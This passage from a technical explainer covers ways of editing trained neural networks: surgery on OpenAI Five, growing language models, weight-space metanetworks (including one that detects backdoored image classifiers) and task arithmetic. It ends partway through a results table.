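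The team had to introduce new actions gradually. They had written a fixed rule for when a dead hero should pay to return to the game. When they gave the network full control of this decision all at once, it chose badly at first and began to adapt its whole strategy to games in which everyone misused the action. They then introduced such changes in a small share of practice games and slowly raised the share to 100%. After each surgery, they also kept the learning rate at zero for several hours so that the optimizer's running averages could adjust to the new weights.

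### Matching weights to inputs

Adding a row of zeros to one matrix is easy, but OpenAI Five took in about 16,000 values at every step, through several sub-networks. Inserting one feature in the middle of a list shifts all the later ones, and weights copied by position then end up attached to the wrong inputs. Raiman, Zhang and Dennison (2019), in *Neural Network Surgery with Sets*, automate the matching. Their goal is that, for every state s of the game,

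F_old(X_old(s); Θ_old) = F_new(X_new(s); Θ_new)

where F is the network, X(s) is the list of input features that describes s, and Θ is the set of weights.

The method starts from a named list of the inputs. Suppose the old list is health at position 0 and damage at position 1, and the new one is health at 0, armour at 1 and damage at 2. The method then builds a map for each network from every feature to the weights it touches. Raiman and colleagues give two ways to build these maps.

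One uses gradients. The program sets a single input to 1 and all the others to 0, runs the network, and looks for weights with a nonzero gradient. In a layer that computes y = f(xW), the gradient for the weight from input a to neuron b is

∂C/∂W_ab = ∂C/∂y_b · f′ · x_a

where C is the loss and f′ is the slope of the activation function. The gradient is zero if x_a is zero, so switching on damage alone picks out damage's row of W. However, the other two factors can also be zero, which hides real connections. A relu neuron with a negative input has a slope of zero, and max pooling sends no gradient to elements that didn't supply the maximum. To build the map, Raiman and colleagues therefore use random positive weights, keep sigmoid-like functions away from their flat ends, and replace max pooling with averaging. None of this harms the trained network, because the map depends on the wiring and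 not on the trained values.

The boolean method runs a copy of the network in which every number is replaced by a set of feature labels. The rules are the same for addition and multiplication:

- When an input meets a weight, the weight's set gains the input's labels, and the result carries the input's labels.
- When two inputs meet, the result carries the labels of both.
- When two weights meet, the result carries no labels.

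In the example, each weight in the health row gets the set {health} and each weight in the damage row gets {damage}. A single run traces every feature, whereas the gradient method tests them one at a time.

Finally, the program compares the old map with the new one. The label {health} is at row 0 in both, so its weights stay there. The label {damage} has moved from row 1 to row 2, so its weights move too. The label {armour} appears only in the new map, so its row needs new weights. Setting them to zero keeps the output the same.

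This method can trace single inputs through only one fully connected layer. Each neuron in that layer adds up all the inputs, so its output is labeled with the set {health, damage}. Every weight in the next layer then gets the same label, which makes the weights indistinguishable. The gradient method has the same limit. Raiman and colleagues argue that one layer is enough for adding or removing inputs, since every input enters the network through some first layer. Whole groups of features can be traced further if the network processes them separately. OpenAI Five had separate sub-networks for allied and enemy units and joined their outputs later, so the weights after the join still had distinct labels for the two groups.

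### Two uses of sets in one system

The sets in this method only record which inputs reach which weights. They do not make the network invariant to the order of its inputs.

OpenAI Five's network also processed sets. Its inputs described up to 189 units, such as heroes, buildings and computer-controlled soldiers, and the heroes had sets of items and abilities. Berner and colleagues used a dedicated module for these unordered sets, and the network pooled its observations into a single vector. It also took the maximum of part of that vector across the five copies of the network, one per hero, so that each copy could use the others' observations. Sharing weights across units also makes surgery easier, because adding a feature to every unit in a set requires only one new row of weights, however many units there are.

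### A test with 12 new features

Raiman and colleagues tested both methods on the version of OpenAI Five that had played Team OG, adding 12 features for each hero. They measured how many of the connections between features and parameters each method found and what share of the original parameters it could transfer.

| Method | Connections found | Parameters transferred | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
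| Gradients, random weights | 49.42% | 94.91% | not given |
| Gradients, random positive weights | 0.52% | 90.13% | not given |
| Gradients, random positive weights, average pooling | 100% | 98.68% | 908 seconds |
| Boolean | 100% | 98.68% | 38 seconds |

The boolean method is about 24 times faster, but that saves less than 15 minutes on a training run of several months. It also works without any special choice of weights or pooling, which is more useful than the speed.

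The transfer figure is less impressive than it looks, because even a method that found only 0.52% of the connections transferred 90% of the parameters. This is probably because most of the network is far from the inputs; the LSTM alone holds 84% of the parameters. Even the best methods left behind 1.32% of the parameters, or about 2 million, and a network that loses some of its original weights will not generally compute the same function. The test did not measure how well the new network played. Raiman and colleagues leave open how to continue training after surgery without disrupting the transferred weights.

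### How much time surgery saved

According to Raiman and colleagues, surgery let OpenAI finish training in 10 months instead of 40. The 40 months comes from multiplying twenty major changes by about two months, the time OpenAI took to train a second agent, Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game and network.

The number of changes is uncertain. A figure caption in the same paper counts 18 major surgeries, which would give 36 months. The appendix to the Dota 2 paper lists 15 dated changes, which would give 30 months, though some entries combine several changes. A bigger problem is the assumption that OpenAI would have retrained fully after every change. Berner and colleagues call the comparison naive and say they would probably have made fewer changes. A team that saved up its changes and restarted five times would also have needed about 10 months, if each restart took as long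 as Rerun. Two months may be too short for the earlier restarts, because Rerun benefited from settings that the team had worked out during the long run.

Rerun also became the better player, winning over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, and it was still improving when the team stopped it. Its training updates used about 150 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 770 for OpenAI Five up to the match with OG. (One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second.) Berner and colleagues acknowledge that the network with surgeries levelled off below the skill that training from scratch could reach. Rerun also had a simpler training schedule, so surgery may not account for the whole gap.

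The surgery tools could not remove inputs, so obsolete ones stayed in the network with constant values. While investigating a failed surgery, a team member found that setting 128 leftover parameters to zero produced a version that won about 55% of games against the unmodified one. The team could not explain why zero was a good value.

So surgery was probably not the best way to get the strongest final network, but it gave OpenAI a strong player at every stage, on which they could test changes that matter only at high skill. It also let them switch to a new version of the game eight days before the match with OG, when there was no time to retrain from scratch.

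### Growing language models

Recent work on growth mostly tests whether a larger language model learns faster if it starts from a smaller one. Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026), in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, find that the larger model does not have to start with the same function as the smaller one. Their method multiplies the old weights by 0.4, fills the new positions with zeros and adds noise to everything. In the two-neuron network, the scaling alone would shrink every output to 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 of its value. The language models grown this way still recovered the smaller model's performance within a few steps, then learned faster than models grown by Net2Net, probably because shrinking the old weights lets the new neurons contribute more.

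In tests with models of 14 million to 1.2 billion parameters, the advantage was most reliable when the model doubled in size. Beyond some growth factor, training from scratch was just as good. The advantage was also largest for short training runs, up to about 20 tokens per parameter, and shrank as training went on.

Unlu (2026), in *Preservation Is Not Enough for Width Growth*, also found that a perfect match at the start is a poor guide to later performance. Unlu doubled the width of a model with 8.5 million parameters and compared several ways of filling the new weights. Exact copies did best over 16 training steps, and also over 128 steps when training included dropout and shuffled data. Without that randomness, the best method over 128 steps kept the old network in one part of the new one and left the rest inactive at first. This fits Chen and colleagues' point that copies need some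 randomness to become different, although the experiment is very small. *SPARKLING* (2026) similarly reports that preserving the signal and breaking the symmetry between copies work better together than either alone.

The smaller model's own training matters as well. From more than 450 runs, Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, fit the formula

L = A · D₁^(−α₁) · D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

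where L is the final loss, D₁ is the number of tokens before growth, D₂ is the number after it, and the other symbols are positive constants. A larger D₁ gives the grown model a better start, but it also brings the exponent of D₂ closer to zero, so each further token helps less. With enough further training, starting from scratch can become the better choice. OpenAI Five's plateau looks similar, though it learned in a very different way.

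Some production training does use growth, although Mallik and colleagues describe it as largely absent. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), on a large language model from the Chinese company Meituan, describes training a 14-layer model on tens of billions of tokens and then stacking two copies to make 28 layers. The stacked model does not compute the same function as the original, because the second copy processes the first one's output. *Stacking Your Transformers* (2024) had found that stacking once worked better than stacking in stages. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) nevertheless used stages to grow a small model into one with 120 billion parameters.

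Growing a trained model can also add a skill. *Grow, Don't Overwrite* (2026) copies the hidden neurons of a transformer's MLP blocks, adjusts the outgoing weights so that the output stays the same, and then trains only the new weights. For a model with a billion parameters, the new weights equal about 60% of the original parameter count. The grown models kept their original performance and did at least as well on the new tasks as models trained with ordinary fine-tuning.

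Freezing the old weights seems to matter for preserving the old function. *What Does Model Growth Really Add?* (2026) added blocks to a model with 253 million parameters, and these blocks at first contributed exactly zero. In one experiment, intended to show how the old function can be lost, it then trained all the weights on a conflicting kind of text. The model's perplexity on the original text, a measure of how poorly it predicts the next token, rose from 25.9 to 127, even though the training data still included some of that text.

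## Networks that read and edit the weights of other networks

A developer can enlarge a network without changing its output by following fixed rules, because the developer knows which weights to copy and which to set to zero. But nobody knows in advance which of a classifier's weights make it treat men and women differently. One alternative to fixed rules is to train a metanetwork on thousands of trained networks to predict a property of a network from its weights, or to output better weights for it.

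### Why a flat list of weights is a poor input

The simplest metanetwork would be an ordinary network that takes the weights as a list. For the two-neuron network y = 3 relu(x) − relu(2x + 1), the list is (1, 0, 3, 2, 1, −1), or (2, 1, −1, 1, 0, 3) with the neurons swapped. Suppose the metanetwork has to output the slope of y for large x. Both neurons are active there, so the slope is the sum of each neuron's incoming weight times its outgoing weight, 1 × 3 + 2 × (−1) = 1. The metanetwork has separate weights for each position in the list, so it has to learn to multiply positions 1 and 3 and separately learn to multiply positions 4 and 6, even though the same neuron can appear in either place.

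A layer of 32 neurons has 32!, or about 2.6 × 10³⁵, orderings, and no training set can cover more than a tiny fraction of them. Two partial remedies are to train on shuffled copies of each network and to sort the neurons into a standard order first. Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2023), in *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces*, found that a metanetwork with the symmetry built in worked significantly better than either.

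### The symmetry group of a network's weights

In a network with several hidden layers, one can reorder each layer independently. Take a network with three weight matrices, and let P₁ and P₂ reorder its two hidden layers. The following change leaves the function the same:

W₁ → P₁W₁, b₁ → P₁b₁

W₂ → P₂W₂P₁ᵀ, b₂ → P₂b₂

W₃ → W₃P₂ᵀ

The middle matrix changes on both sides because its columns belong to neurons in the first hidden layer and its rows to neurons in the second. The inputs and outputs keep their order because each has a fixed meaning, such as a person's age. The combined reorderings of the hidden layers form the permutation symmetry group of the weights, which Navon and colleagues write as S_n₁ × S_n₂ × …, where S_n stands for the n! orderings of n items. With two hidden layers of 32 neurons each, the group has about 7 × 10⁷⁰ members.

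### Layers made of row and column sums

Symmetry leaves the equivariant layer for a simple set with only two free values. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals*, applied the same reasoning to weight matrices. In their layer, the new value for the weight from neuron k to neuron j is a learned combination of:

- the weight itself
- the sum of the weights into neuron j, and the sum of the weights out of it
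- the sum of the weights into neuron k, and the sum of the weights out of it
- the sum of each whole weight matrix in the network

The learned coefficients depend on the layer but not on j or k, so reordering the neurons only reorders the results. Suppose a neuron's new incoming weight is the old one, plus the sum of all the incoming weights, minus the neuron's outgoing weight. In the two-neuron network, A's new incoming weight is 1 + 3 − 3 = 1 and B's is 2 + 3 + 1 = 6. Swapping the two neurons swaps these results.

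The saving is very large. A network with 10 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and 2 outputs has 4,864 weights, not counting biases. An ordinary linear layer that maps this list to another of the same length has 4,864², or about 23.7 million, coefficients. The layer above has 22. (In practice, a metanetwork keeps several numbers per weight, and each coefficient becomes a small matrix.)

This version also allows reordering of the inputs and outputs, which is too much symmetry, so Zhou and colleagues attach position labels to the weights at both ends of the network. Navon and colleagues allow reordering of only the hidden neurons. Their layers combine pooling over neurons, broadcasting (copying a pooled value back to every neuron) and fully connected maps for the inputs and outputs. Zhou and colleagues say the two designs are mathematically equivalent when both allow reordering of only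 the hidden neurons. However, the layer's size then grows with the square of the number of inputs and outputs, which can be impractical for a classifier with tens of thousands of classes.

Both kinds of layer output one value per weight, so an editor built from them does not have to compress a whole network into one summed vector.

A metanetwork that predicts a single number does pool at the end. Zhou and colleagues trained such metanetworks to predict the test accuracy of small image classifiers. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one, to measure how well the metanetworks ranked the classifiers. Their best version scored 0.934 on classifiers of greyscale photographs and 0.931 on classifiers of house numbers. A much simpler method that uses only summary statistics of each layer scored 0.915 and 0.843. Statistics such as the mean also ignore the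 order of the neurons, which may partly explain why this method does so well.

### One message-passing step

The layers above have coefficients for each layer of the input network, so they fit only one depth. Graph metanetworks, which Lim and colleagues and Kofinas and colleagues introduced in 2024, accept networks of different shapes. They treat each neuron as a node and each weight as an edge between two nodes. Ma, Dayan and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Graph Metanetworks*, write one step of such a model roughly as follows:

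message from j to i = ψ(edge between j and i, value of j)

new value of i = χ(value of i, sum of messages from the previous layer, sum of messages from the next layer)

new value of an edge = ω(edge, values of its two ends)

ψ, χ and ω are small trained networks, with separate versions of ψ for forward and backward messages. All nodes share these networks, and each node sums the messages it receives, so the order of the neurons has no effect.

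Simple formulas can stand in for the trained functions. In the two-neuron network, let every node start with its bias, except the input, which has no bias and starts with 1. A forward message is the weight times the sender's value, and a backward message is the weight alone. Each node adds the messages it receives to its old value.

| Node | Old value | From the previous layer | From the next layer | New value |
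|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input x | 1 | none | 1 + 2 = 3 | 4 |
| Neuron A | 0 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Neuron B | 1 | 2 × 1 = 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Output y | 0 | 3 × 0 + (−1) × 1 = −1 | none | −1 |

Each edge adds the old values of its two ends to its own. A's incoming weight goes from 1 to 2 and B's from 2 to 4, while A's outgoing weight stays at 3 and B's goes from −1 to 0. After one step, A's value depends only on its own bias and weights and its neighbours' values. After a second step, it also depends on B, because information about B has reached A through x and y.

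With other formulas, the same procedure computes the network's output. If x is 2 and each hidden neuron applies relu to its bias plus its forward messages, the first step sets A to 2 and B to 5. The second sets y to 3 × 2 − 5 = 1, the network's output at x = 2. Navon and colleagues prove that their layers can approximate this calculation too. A metanetwork can therefore, in principle, base its answer on what a network computes, not only on statistics of its weights.

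### Rescaled neurons and LoRA adapters

A metanetwork that respects only reordering can still give different outputs for rescaled versions of the same relu neuron, such as (2, 1, −1) and (4, 2, −½). In *Monomial Matrix Group Equivariant Neural Functional Networks*, Tran, Tran-Huu and colleagues (2024) identified which linear changes can be applied before or after common activation functions with the same result. For relu, these are reorderings combined with multiplication by positive numbers. For tanh and sine, they are reorderings combined with changes of sign, since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z) and sine behaves the same way. Tran and colleagues built layers that respect these changes. The number of coefficients grows only linearly with the number of layers and their sizes, and the results were competitive with those of earlier designs.

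LoRA adapters have a larger symmetry, because no nonlinear function separates their two thin matrices. An adapter of width 2 adds

BA = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂

to a weight matrix, where b₁ and b₂ are the columns of B, and a₁ and a₂ are the rows of A. The two terms, which are rank-one updates, are interchangeable, and one can double b₁ while halving a₁. One can also mix them:

b₁(a₁ − a₂) + (b₁ + b₂)a₂ = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂

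More generally, BR and R⁻¹A give the same adapter for every invertible matrix R. At width 8, R has 64 entries, so every adapter belongs to a 64-dimensional family of equivalent ones, in addition to its 8! = 40,320 orderings. A metanetwork could avoid the problem by taking the product BA as input, but BA is as large as the full weight matrix. Putterman and colleagues instead designed metanetworks that take the thin matrices as input and respect the whole symmetry.

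### From reading to editing

To edit a network, a metanetwork outputs a correction for every weight:

new weights = old weights + γ × F(old weights)

F is the metanetwork and γ is a learned number. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis, 2025) starts γ at 0.1, which keeps the first edits small. If F produced the edge changes in the example above, (1, 2, 0, 1), then with γ = 0.1 the weights (1, 2, 3, −1) would become (1.1, 2.2, 3, −0.9), and the network's output at x = 1 would rise from 0 to 0.42. Because F is equivariant, reordering the neurons before the edit does not change the function the edited network computes.

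Training needs no examples of correct edits. At each step, the metanetwork edits a batch of trained networks, and the program runs the old and new versions on the same data. The loss for each network is

d(old function, new function) + λ × r(new network)

where d measures how much the outputs changed, r measures how far the new network is from meeting the requirement, and λ sets the balance between them. Gradient descent then changes the metanetwork's own weights to reduce the average loss. After training, an edit takes a single run of the metanetwork and needs no data.

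The first convincing edits of this kind were to networks that each store one image. Such a network takes the coordinates of a point and outputs its colour or brightness, so changing the weights changes the picture. Zhou and colleagues trained metanetworks to thicken handwritten digits (dilation) and to raise the contrast of small photographs. The target was the picture that ordinary image software would produce. Across their tasks, the equivariant metanetworks consistently did better than methods without equivariance. These edits have little practical value because image software already does them well, but they are a good test because the right answer is known.

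### Editing classifiers to meet new requirements

The 2025 paper applies this method to requirements that may arise after a network is already in use. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues tested three:

- Data minimisation, a principle of European data protection law, asks a system to use no more personal data than it needs. The loss counts the inputs that the network still uses.
- Fairness here means similar error rates across groups. If a classifier recognises 80% of high earners among men but 60% among women, and wrongly flags 10% and 5% of the others, the loss is the larger gap, 20 points.
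- Pruning removes weights to save computation. The loss counts the weights that remain.

A count does not change smoothly, so it has no useful gradient. For the two counts, the metanetwork therefore also outputs a score between 0 and 1 for every input or weight. The program rounds the scores to decide what to remove, but computes gradients as if it had not rounded them. All three tests measure change in the outputs with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical.

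For each of two standard data sets, Adult (census records) and Bank Marketing, the team trained 4,000 small networks with varied settings and saved each at three points, which gave 12,000 networks. The networks had one to four hidden layers of 32 to 64 neurons. On networks held out from training, the metanetwork balanced meeting the requirement and preserving the outputs better than nearly all the alternatives. Its lead was largest when it removed many inputs or weights, because it could adjust the remaining weights to compensate.

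The paper also gives the time needed to edit one network on the Adult data:

| Requirement | Metanetwork | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer inputs | 0.03 s | about 32 s |
| Fairness between groups | 0.03 s | 0.08 to 4.36 s |
| Fewer weights | 0.03 s | 0.003 to 0.41 s |

The alternatives for removing inputs first ranked the inputs by importance, and one then retrained the network. The fairness alternatives mostly adjusted the classifier's decisions after training. The pruning alternatives ranged from removing weights at random to shortened versions of two well-known methods, SNIP and Lottery Ticket.

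The speed advantage in the table matters mainly to someone with many similar networks to edit, since saving a few seconds per edit hardly justifies training thousands of networks first. In the pruning test, though, about a quarter of the training networks was enough to come close to the best results. The fairness comparison also favours the metanetwork, because it was trained to minimise the same divergence that the test measured, whereas a method such as ThresholdOpt maximises accuracy while satisfying the fairness rule. A small divergence means only that the new network's outputs are close to the old one's, including where the old one was wrong.

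Edits can also be combined. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues applied a metanetwork for data minimisation and then one for pruning, in 30 pairings with different balances. The pairs did better than the best alternatives applied one after the other, even though each metanetwork was trained separately. The first edit apparently left networks normal enough for the second metanetwork to edit well.

Each metanetwork works for only one task, so an editor trained on census classifiers cannot edit bank classifiers. The paper also recommends against fully automatic use, since people have to decide how much change in behaviour to accept in order to meet a requirement.

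### How large the networks are now

A graph metanetwork stores several numbers for every weight at every message-passing layer, which uses a lot of memory. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis, 2026) found that for vision transformers with about 21 million weights, a second layer did not fit on a 64 GB GPU. The farthest nodes in the transformer's graph are also 27 steps apart, so one or two layers are too few for information to cross it.

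The metanetwork runs one step on the full graph and then uses a version of Deep Sets to pool the neurons of each layer into a single node. This shrinks the vision transformer's graph from 46,951 nodes and almost 20 million edges to 88 nodes and 123 edges, so further steps take almost no compute. For editing, the metanetwork copies the results back to the individual neurons and combines them with the values saved from the first step. Without these saved values, all neurons in a layer would get the same information.

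The largest networks that Kalogeropoulos and colleagues edit in this way are ResNet-18 image classifiers, with about 11 million weights each. A simple rule removes the smallest weights, and the metanetwork adjusts the rest in 60 milliseconds. Ordinary fine-tuning needed about 10 steps to match the edit when 80% of the weights remained, 50 steps at 50% and 200 steps at 20%. These are short runs for a network of this size, so the edit saves little computation, though unlike fine-tuning it needs no images. At 20%, fine-tuning also worked better when it started from the edited network. After 1,500 steps, the loss of accuracy was half as large as without the edit. At 50% and 80%, the edit made no difference after that many steps.

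Reading is possible at a larger scale. A less computationally demanding version of the metanetwork can process a vision transformer with 86 million weights on one GPU. Knyazev and colleagues used a graph metanetwork to forecast how weights would change during training. They tested it on a language model with about 111 million weights, but had to sample 5% of the edges. Both models are much smaller than Llama 3 8B. Learned editors of facts in large language models avoid this problem of scale by taking a gradient for each edit as input instead of all the weights.

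Networks that read weights can detect backdoors, which make a classifier give a chosen answer whenever an image contains a hidden trigger. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues trained 200 backdoored ResNet-18 networks for each of three attacks. The best hierarchical metanetwork separated them from clean networks almost perfectly. A graph metanetwork without pooled layers did little better than chance on the two less visible triggers, while simple layer statistics did nearly as well as the hierarchical model. Each detector had trained on examples of the attack it was tested on, so the results give little evidence of how well it would detect new ones.

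Metanetworks also perform poorly on networks of unfamiliar origin. The vision transformers were many fine-tuned versions of five pretrained models. When a metanetwork trained on versions of four of these models ranked versions of the fifth by accuracy, Kendall's τ was 0.20, compared with 0.89 for versions of familiar models. Much of what it had learned was apparently specific to the starting weights.

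### Transfer from narrow to wide networks

Memory would be less of an obstacle if a metanetwork could train on small networks and then work on large ones. Ma and colleagues start from the same kind of widening as Net2Net. Copying both hidden neurons of the two-neuron network splits the outgoing weights 3 and −1 into 1.5, 1.5, −0.5 and −0.5. A metanetwork that sums messages can produce different outputs for the small and large networks, even though both compute the same function.

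The fix is to multiply each weight by the number of neurons in the layer it comes from, and to take means instead of sums. The scaled outgoing weights are then 6 and −2 in the small network and 6, 6, −2 and −2 in the large one, so any function of these weights has the same mean in both. A stricter version uses the weights only to multiply the values of neighbouring nodes, as the original network does. This makes the metanetwork less sensitive to small weight changes that barely affect the original network's function.

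Ma and colleagues trained metanetworks on narrow networks and tested them on wider ones trained separately from random weights. Both changes helped on every task. The stricter version kept nearly the same score up to 42 times the original width, but only when the input networks were trained with μP, a rule that adjusts the initial weights and learning rates so that training goes similarly at every width. Results were worse with the usual settings. This restricts the method's use on downloaded models, because the user cannot choose how they were trained. The tests covered only predictions, such as a classifier's accuracy, so it is still unknown whether edits would transfer as well. Ma and colleagues leave transfer to deeper networks for future work.

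### Whether strict symmetry helps

Respecting symmetry usually helps, especially when training data is scarce. On the full set of ResNet-18 networks, the ordinary graph metanetwork ranked networks by accuracy with a τ of 0.900. SANE, which feeds pieces of the weight matrices to a transformer and does not respect the symmetry, scored 0.633. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SANE, which had about a fifth as much training data as in its original tests. Ma and colleagues' results also support constraining the model, since their most restricted version transferred best and lost no measurable accuracy at the original width.

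Tran, Guérand and colleagues (2026), in *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks*, argue that strict equivariance nevertheless asks for more than an editor needs. If g is a symmetry, such as a reordering or rescaling, strict equivariance requires F(gθ) = gF(θ) for all weights θ, where F(θ) now stands for the complete new weights. But the edited function is also the same if F(gθ) = g′F(θ) for some other symmetry g′. They obtain this looser property with layers of the form

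F(θ) = α(θ)β(θ)

where β is an ordinary equivariant layer and α chooses a symmetry to apply to its output. Gradient descent requires α to change smoothly, and there is no smooth path from one ordering of neurons to another, so the added freedom comes from continuous symmetries such as rescaling. Adding these layers to existing metanetworks improved their results considerably, with only slightly more parameters.

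The looser rule is safe only when it applies to the complete new weights. If a metanetwork instead outputs a correction to add to the old weights, the correction must use the same order and scale as those weights, or it will change the wrong neurons or change them by the wrong amount. The rule can't be loosened for a metanetwork that only predicts a number, because it must predict exactly the same number for any two sets of weights that compute the same function.

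## Adding and subtracting weight differences

Training a metanetwork to edit classifiers takes thousands of trained networks. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) introduced a much simpler method, task arithmetic, which adds task vectors to a model's weights or subtracts them.

### Four operations

If a model has weights θ₀ before fine-tuning and θ₁ after it, the task vector is

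τ = θ₁ − θ₀

Applying it to a model with weights θ gives θ + λτ. Developers choose the number λ by trying several values on held-out data. There are four basic operations:

- Scaling changes λ. A value of 0.5 applies half the change, and a value of 1 turns the original model into the fine-tuned one.
- Addition, τ_A + τ_B, combines two skills in one model.
- Negation, −τ, weakens the behaviour that the fine-tuning strengthened.
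- Analogy, τ_C + (τ_B − τ_A), builds a vector for a task D that relates to C as B relates to A.

Suppose a model has only two weights, (1.0, 2.0). Fine-tuning on task A gives (1.4, 1.7) and fine-tuning on task B gives (1.1, 2.5), so the task vectors are (0.4, −0.3) and (0.1, 0.5). Their sum is (0.5, 0.2). The vectors partly cancel on the second weight, so adding both to the model raises that weight by 0.2, whereas fine-tuning on task A alone lowered it by 0.3 and fine-tuning on task B alone raised it by 0.5.

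Task vectors can be added in any order with the same result, but the result of fine-tuning on one task after another depends on the order. For example, a single weight might start at 0, with a loss that is lowest at 1 for task A and at −1 for task B. Training fully on A and then on B ends at −1, while the reverse order ends at 1. The task vectors are 1 and −1, which add up to 0 in either order, so adding them leaves the model unchanged and it learns neither task.

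### The first tests

Ilharco and colleagues tried to make GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, less toxic. They first made it more toxic by fine-tuning it on highly toxic online comments, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. They used an automatic classifier to rate the toxicity of a thousand texts from each version and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text to check for general damage.

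| Version of the model | Toxic texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Trained to predict toxic comments badly | 0.0% | over 10¹⁰ |
| Random vector of the same size added | 4.8% | 16.4 |

The random vector had no effect, so the direction of the change matters, not only its size. Training the model to be bad at predicting toxic comments removed toxic text only by ruining the model. Negation also led to fewer toxic texts than fine-tuning on non-toxic comments did (8 against 18), but that difference is fairly weak evidence.

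The image tests used CLIP, a family of OpenAI models that match pictures with text labels. The eight tasks included recognising cars, traffic signs, handwritten digits and satellite images. Subtracting a task's vector from the largest model cut accuracy on that task from 64.8% to 19.0% on average. Accuracy on ImageNet, a general test of photo classification, fell from 75.5% to 72.9%, the same loss as when a random vector was subtracted. However, untrained networks score about 5% on these eight tasks, so the edited model could still do them to some extent. Separate tests would be needed to show that an ability is gone, because low accuracy alone doesn't prove it.

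Adding two task vectors gave a single model with, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of two specialised ones. With all eight, the best model kept 91.2%. For four language tasks, Ilharco and colleagues also searched 427 models on the Hugging Face Hub, a public repository, for task vectors to add to their own fine-tuned models, but this raised the average score only from 78.1 to 78.6.

One analogy produced a classifier of Yelp reviews without using any labelled ones. It combined a task vector for classifying Amazon reviews as positive or negative with the difference between two vectors from ordinary language-model training, one on Yelp text and one on Amazon text. Adding the difference raised accuracy from 88.6% to 89.9% for the smallest version of T5, a Google language model, compared with 91.1% from training on labelled Yelp reviews. For the largest version, accuracy rose only from 95.0% to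 95.1%. Analogies between photographs and sketches improved accuracy by 3.4 percentage points over the pretrained model, about as much as labelling a hundred examples.

### Why the effects of two changes can add up

The combined effect of small weight changes is close to the sum of their separate effects, but this often isn't true of large changes. In the network y = 3 relu(x) − relu(2x + 1), neuron A contributes 1 × 3 = 3 to the output at x = 1. Raising either its incoming or its outgoing weight by 10% adds 0.3, and raising both adds 0.63, which is close to 0.6. Doubling either weight adds 3, but doubling both adds 9 instead of 6.

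For a small change τ, any smooth network satisfies

f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + τ · ∇f(x; θ₀)

where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. If this linear approximation were exact, the effects of task vectors would add up exactly. An early explanation of task arithmetic was that fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the approximation holds.

In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) tested this by replacing CLIP models with their linear approximations. For the smallest model, ViT-B/32, adding eight task vectors gave an average accuracy of 71.4% in the original network but only 57.1% in the linear approximation. Task arithmetic therefore also depends on the nonlinear parts of the network.

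Linearity would not be enough in any case. A task vector for digits that also changes the model's answers about cars does harm even if its effects add up perfectly. What task arithmetic needs is that each vector affects only inputs from its own task, a property that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call weight disentanglement. For two tasks, f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) must equal

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁) if x belongs to task 1

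f(x; θ₀ + α₂τ₂) if x belongs to task 2

f(x; θ₀) if x belongs to neither

One measure of how far a model falls short is how often adding the other task's vector changes its predicted label. In CLIP, such changes were rare when α₁ and α₂ were small but common once they exceeded 1, which fits the finding that λ usually works best below 1.

The linear approximations were more disentangled than the real networks, but less accurate on single tasks. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the linear approximation itself. For ViT-B/32, this raised accuracy after addition from 71.4% to 76.5%. Negation lowered accuracy on the target task to 10.9%, compared with 24.0% for ordinary task vectors.

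Disentanglement seems to come from pretraining. ViT-B/32 networks fine-tuned from a shared set of random weights averaged 48.5% accuracy on single tasks, but adding their task vectors gave 5.5%, about the same as an untrained network.

Ilharco and colleagues suggested that task vectors combine well because they are nearly perpendicular, so the products of their matching entries add up to about zero. Vectors for related tasks, such as two kinds of digit recognition, were exceptions. But perpendicular vectors can still conflict. For example, (0.3, 0.3) and (0.3, −0.3) are perpendicular, but their second entries cancel when added. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) proves that a property called TFS guarantees disentanglement and also makes weight vectors perpendicular. TFS is too hard to enforce directly, so the paper's training method, OrthoReg, encourages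 perpendicular weights instead. This improved several versions of task arithmetic.

### Aligned and contradictory tasks

How well addition and negation work also depends on how the tasks are related. In *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove conditions under which these edits work for a one-layer transformer with one attention head. Each input contains tokens of two opposing kinds, and the correct label depends on which kind is more common. The edited weights are θ₀ + τ₁ + λτ₂, and α is the correlation between the tasks.

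For unrelated or aligned tasks (α ≥ 0), the model learns both if λ ≥ 1 − α + β, where β is a small constant. When the tasks are closely aligned, a small λ is enough because τ₁ already provides most of what task 2 needs. If the tasks are unrelated, the model performs badly on task 2, as negation requires, when λ ≤ 0. This is a weak notion of forgetting, since it includes λ = 0, where the second task vector isn't added at all. For contradictory tasks (α < 0), λ must lie between about −1/α² and 1/α, up to constant factors.

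Li and colleagues also trained networks to tell odd digits from even ones in coloured images. Colour predicted the answer in the same way in both data sets (aligned), in opposite ways (contradictory) or in only one (unrelated). Li and colleagues tried values of λ from −1 to 2 and report the best value for each goal. Guessing would score 50%.

| Relation between tasks | Goal | Best λ | Accuracy on task 1 | Accuracy on task 2 |
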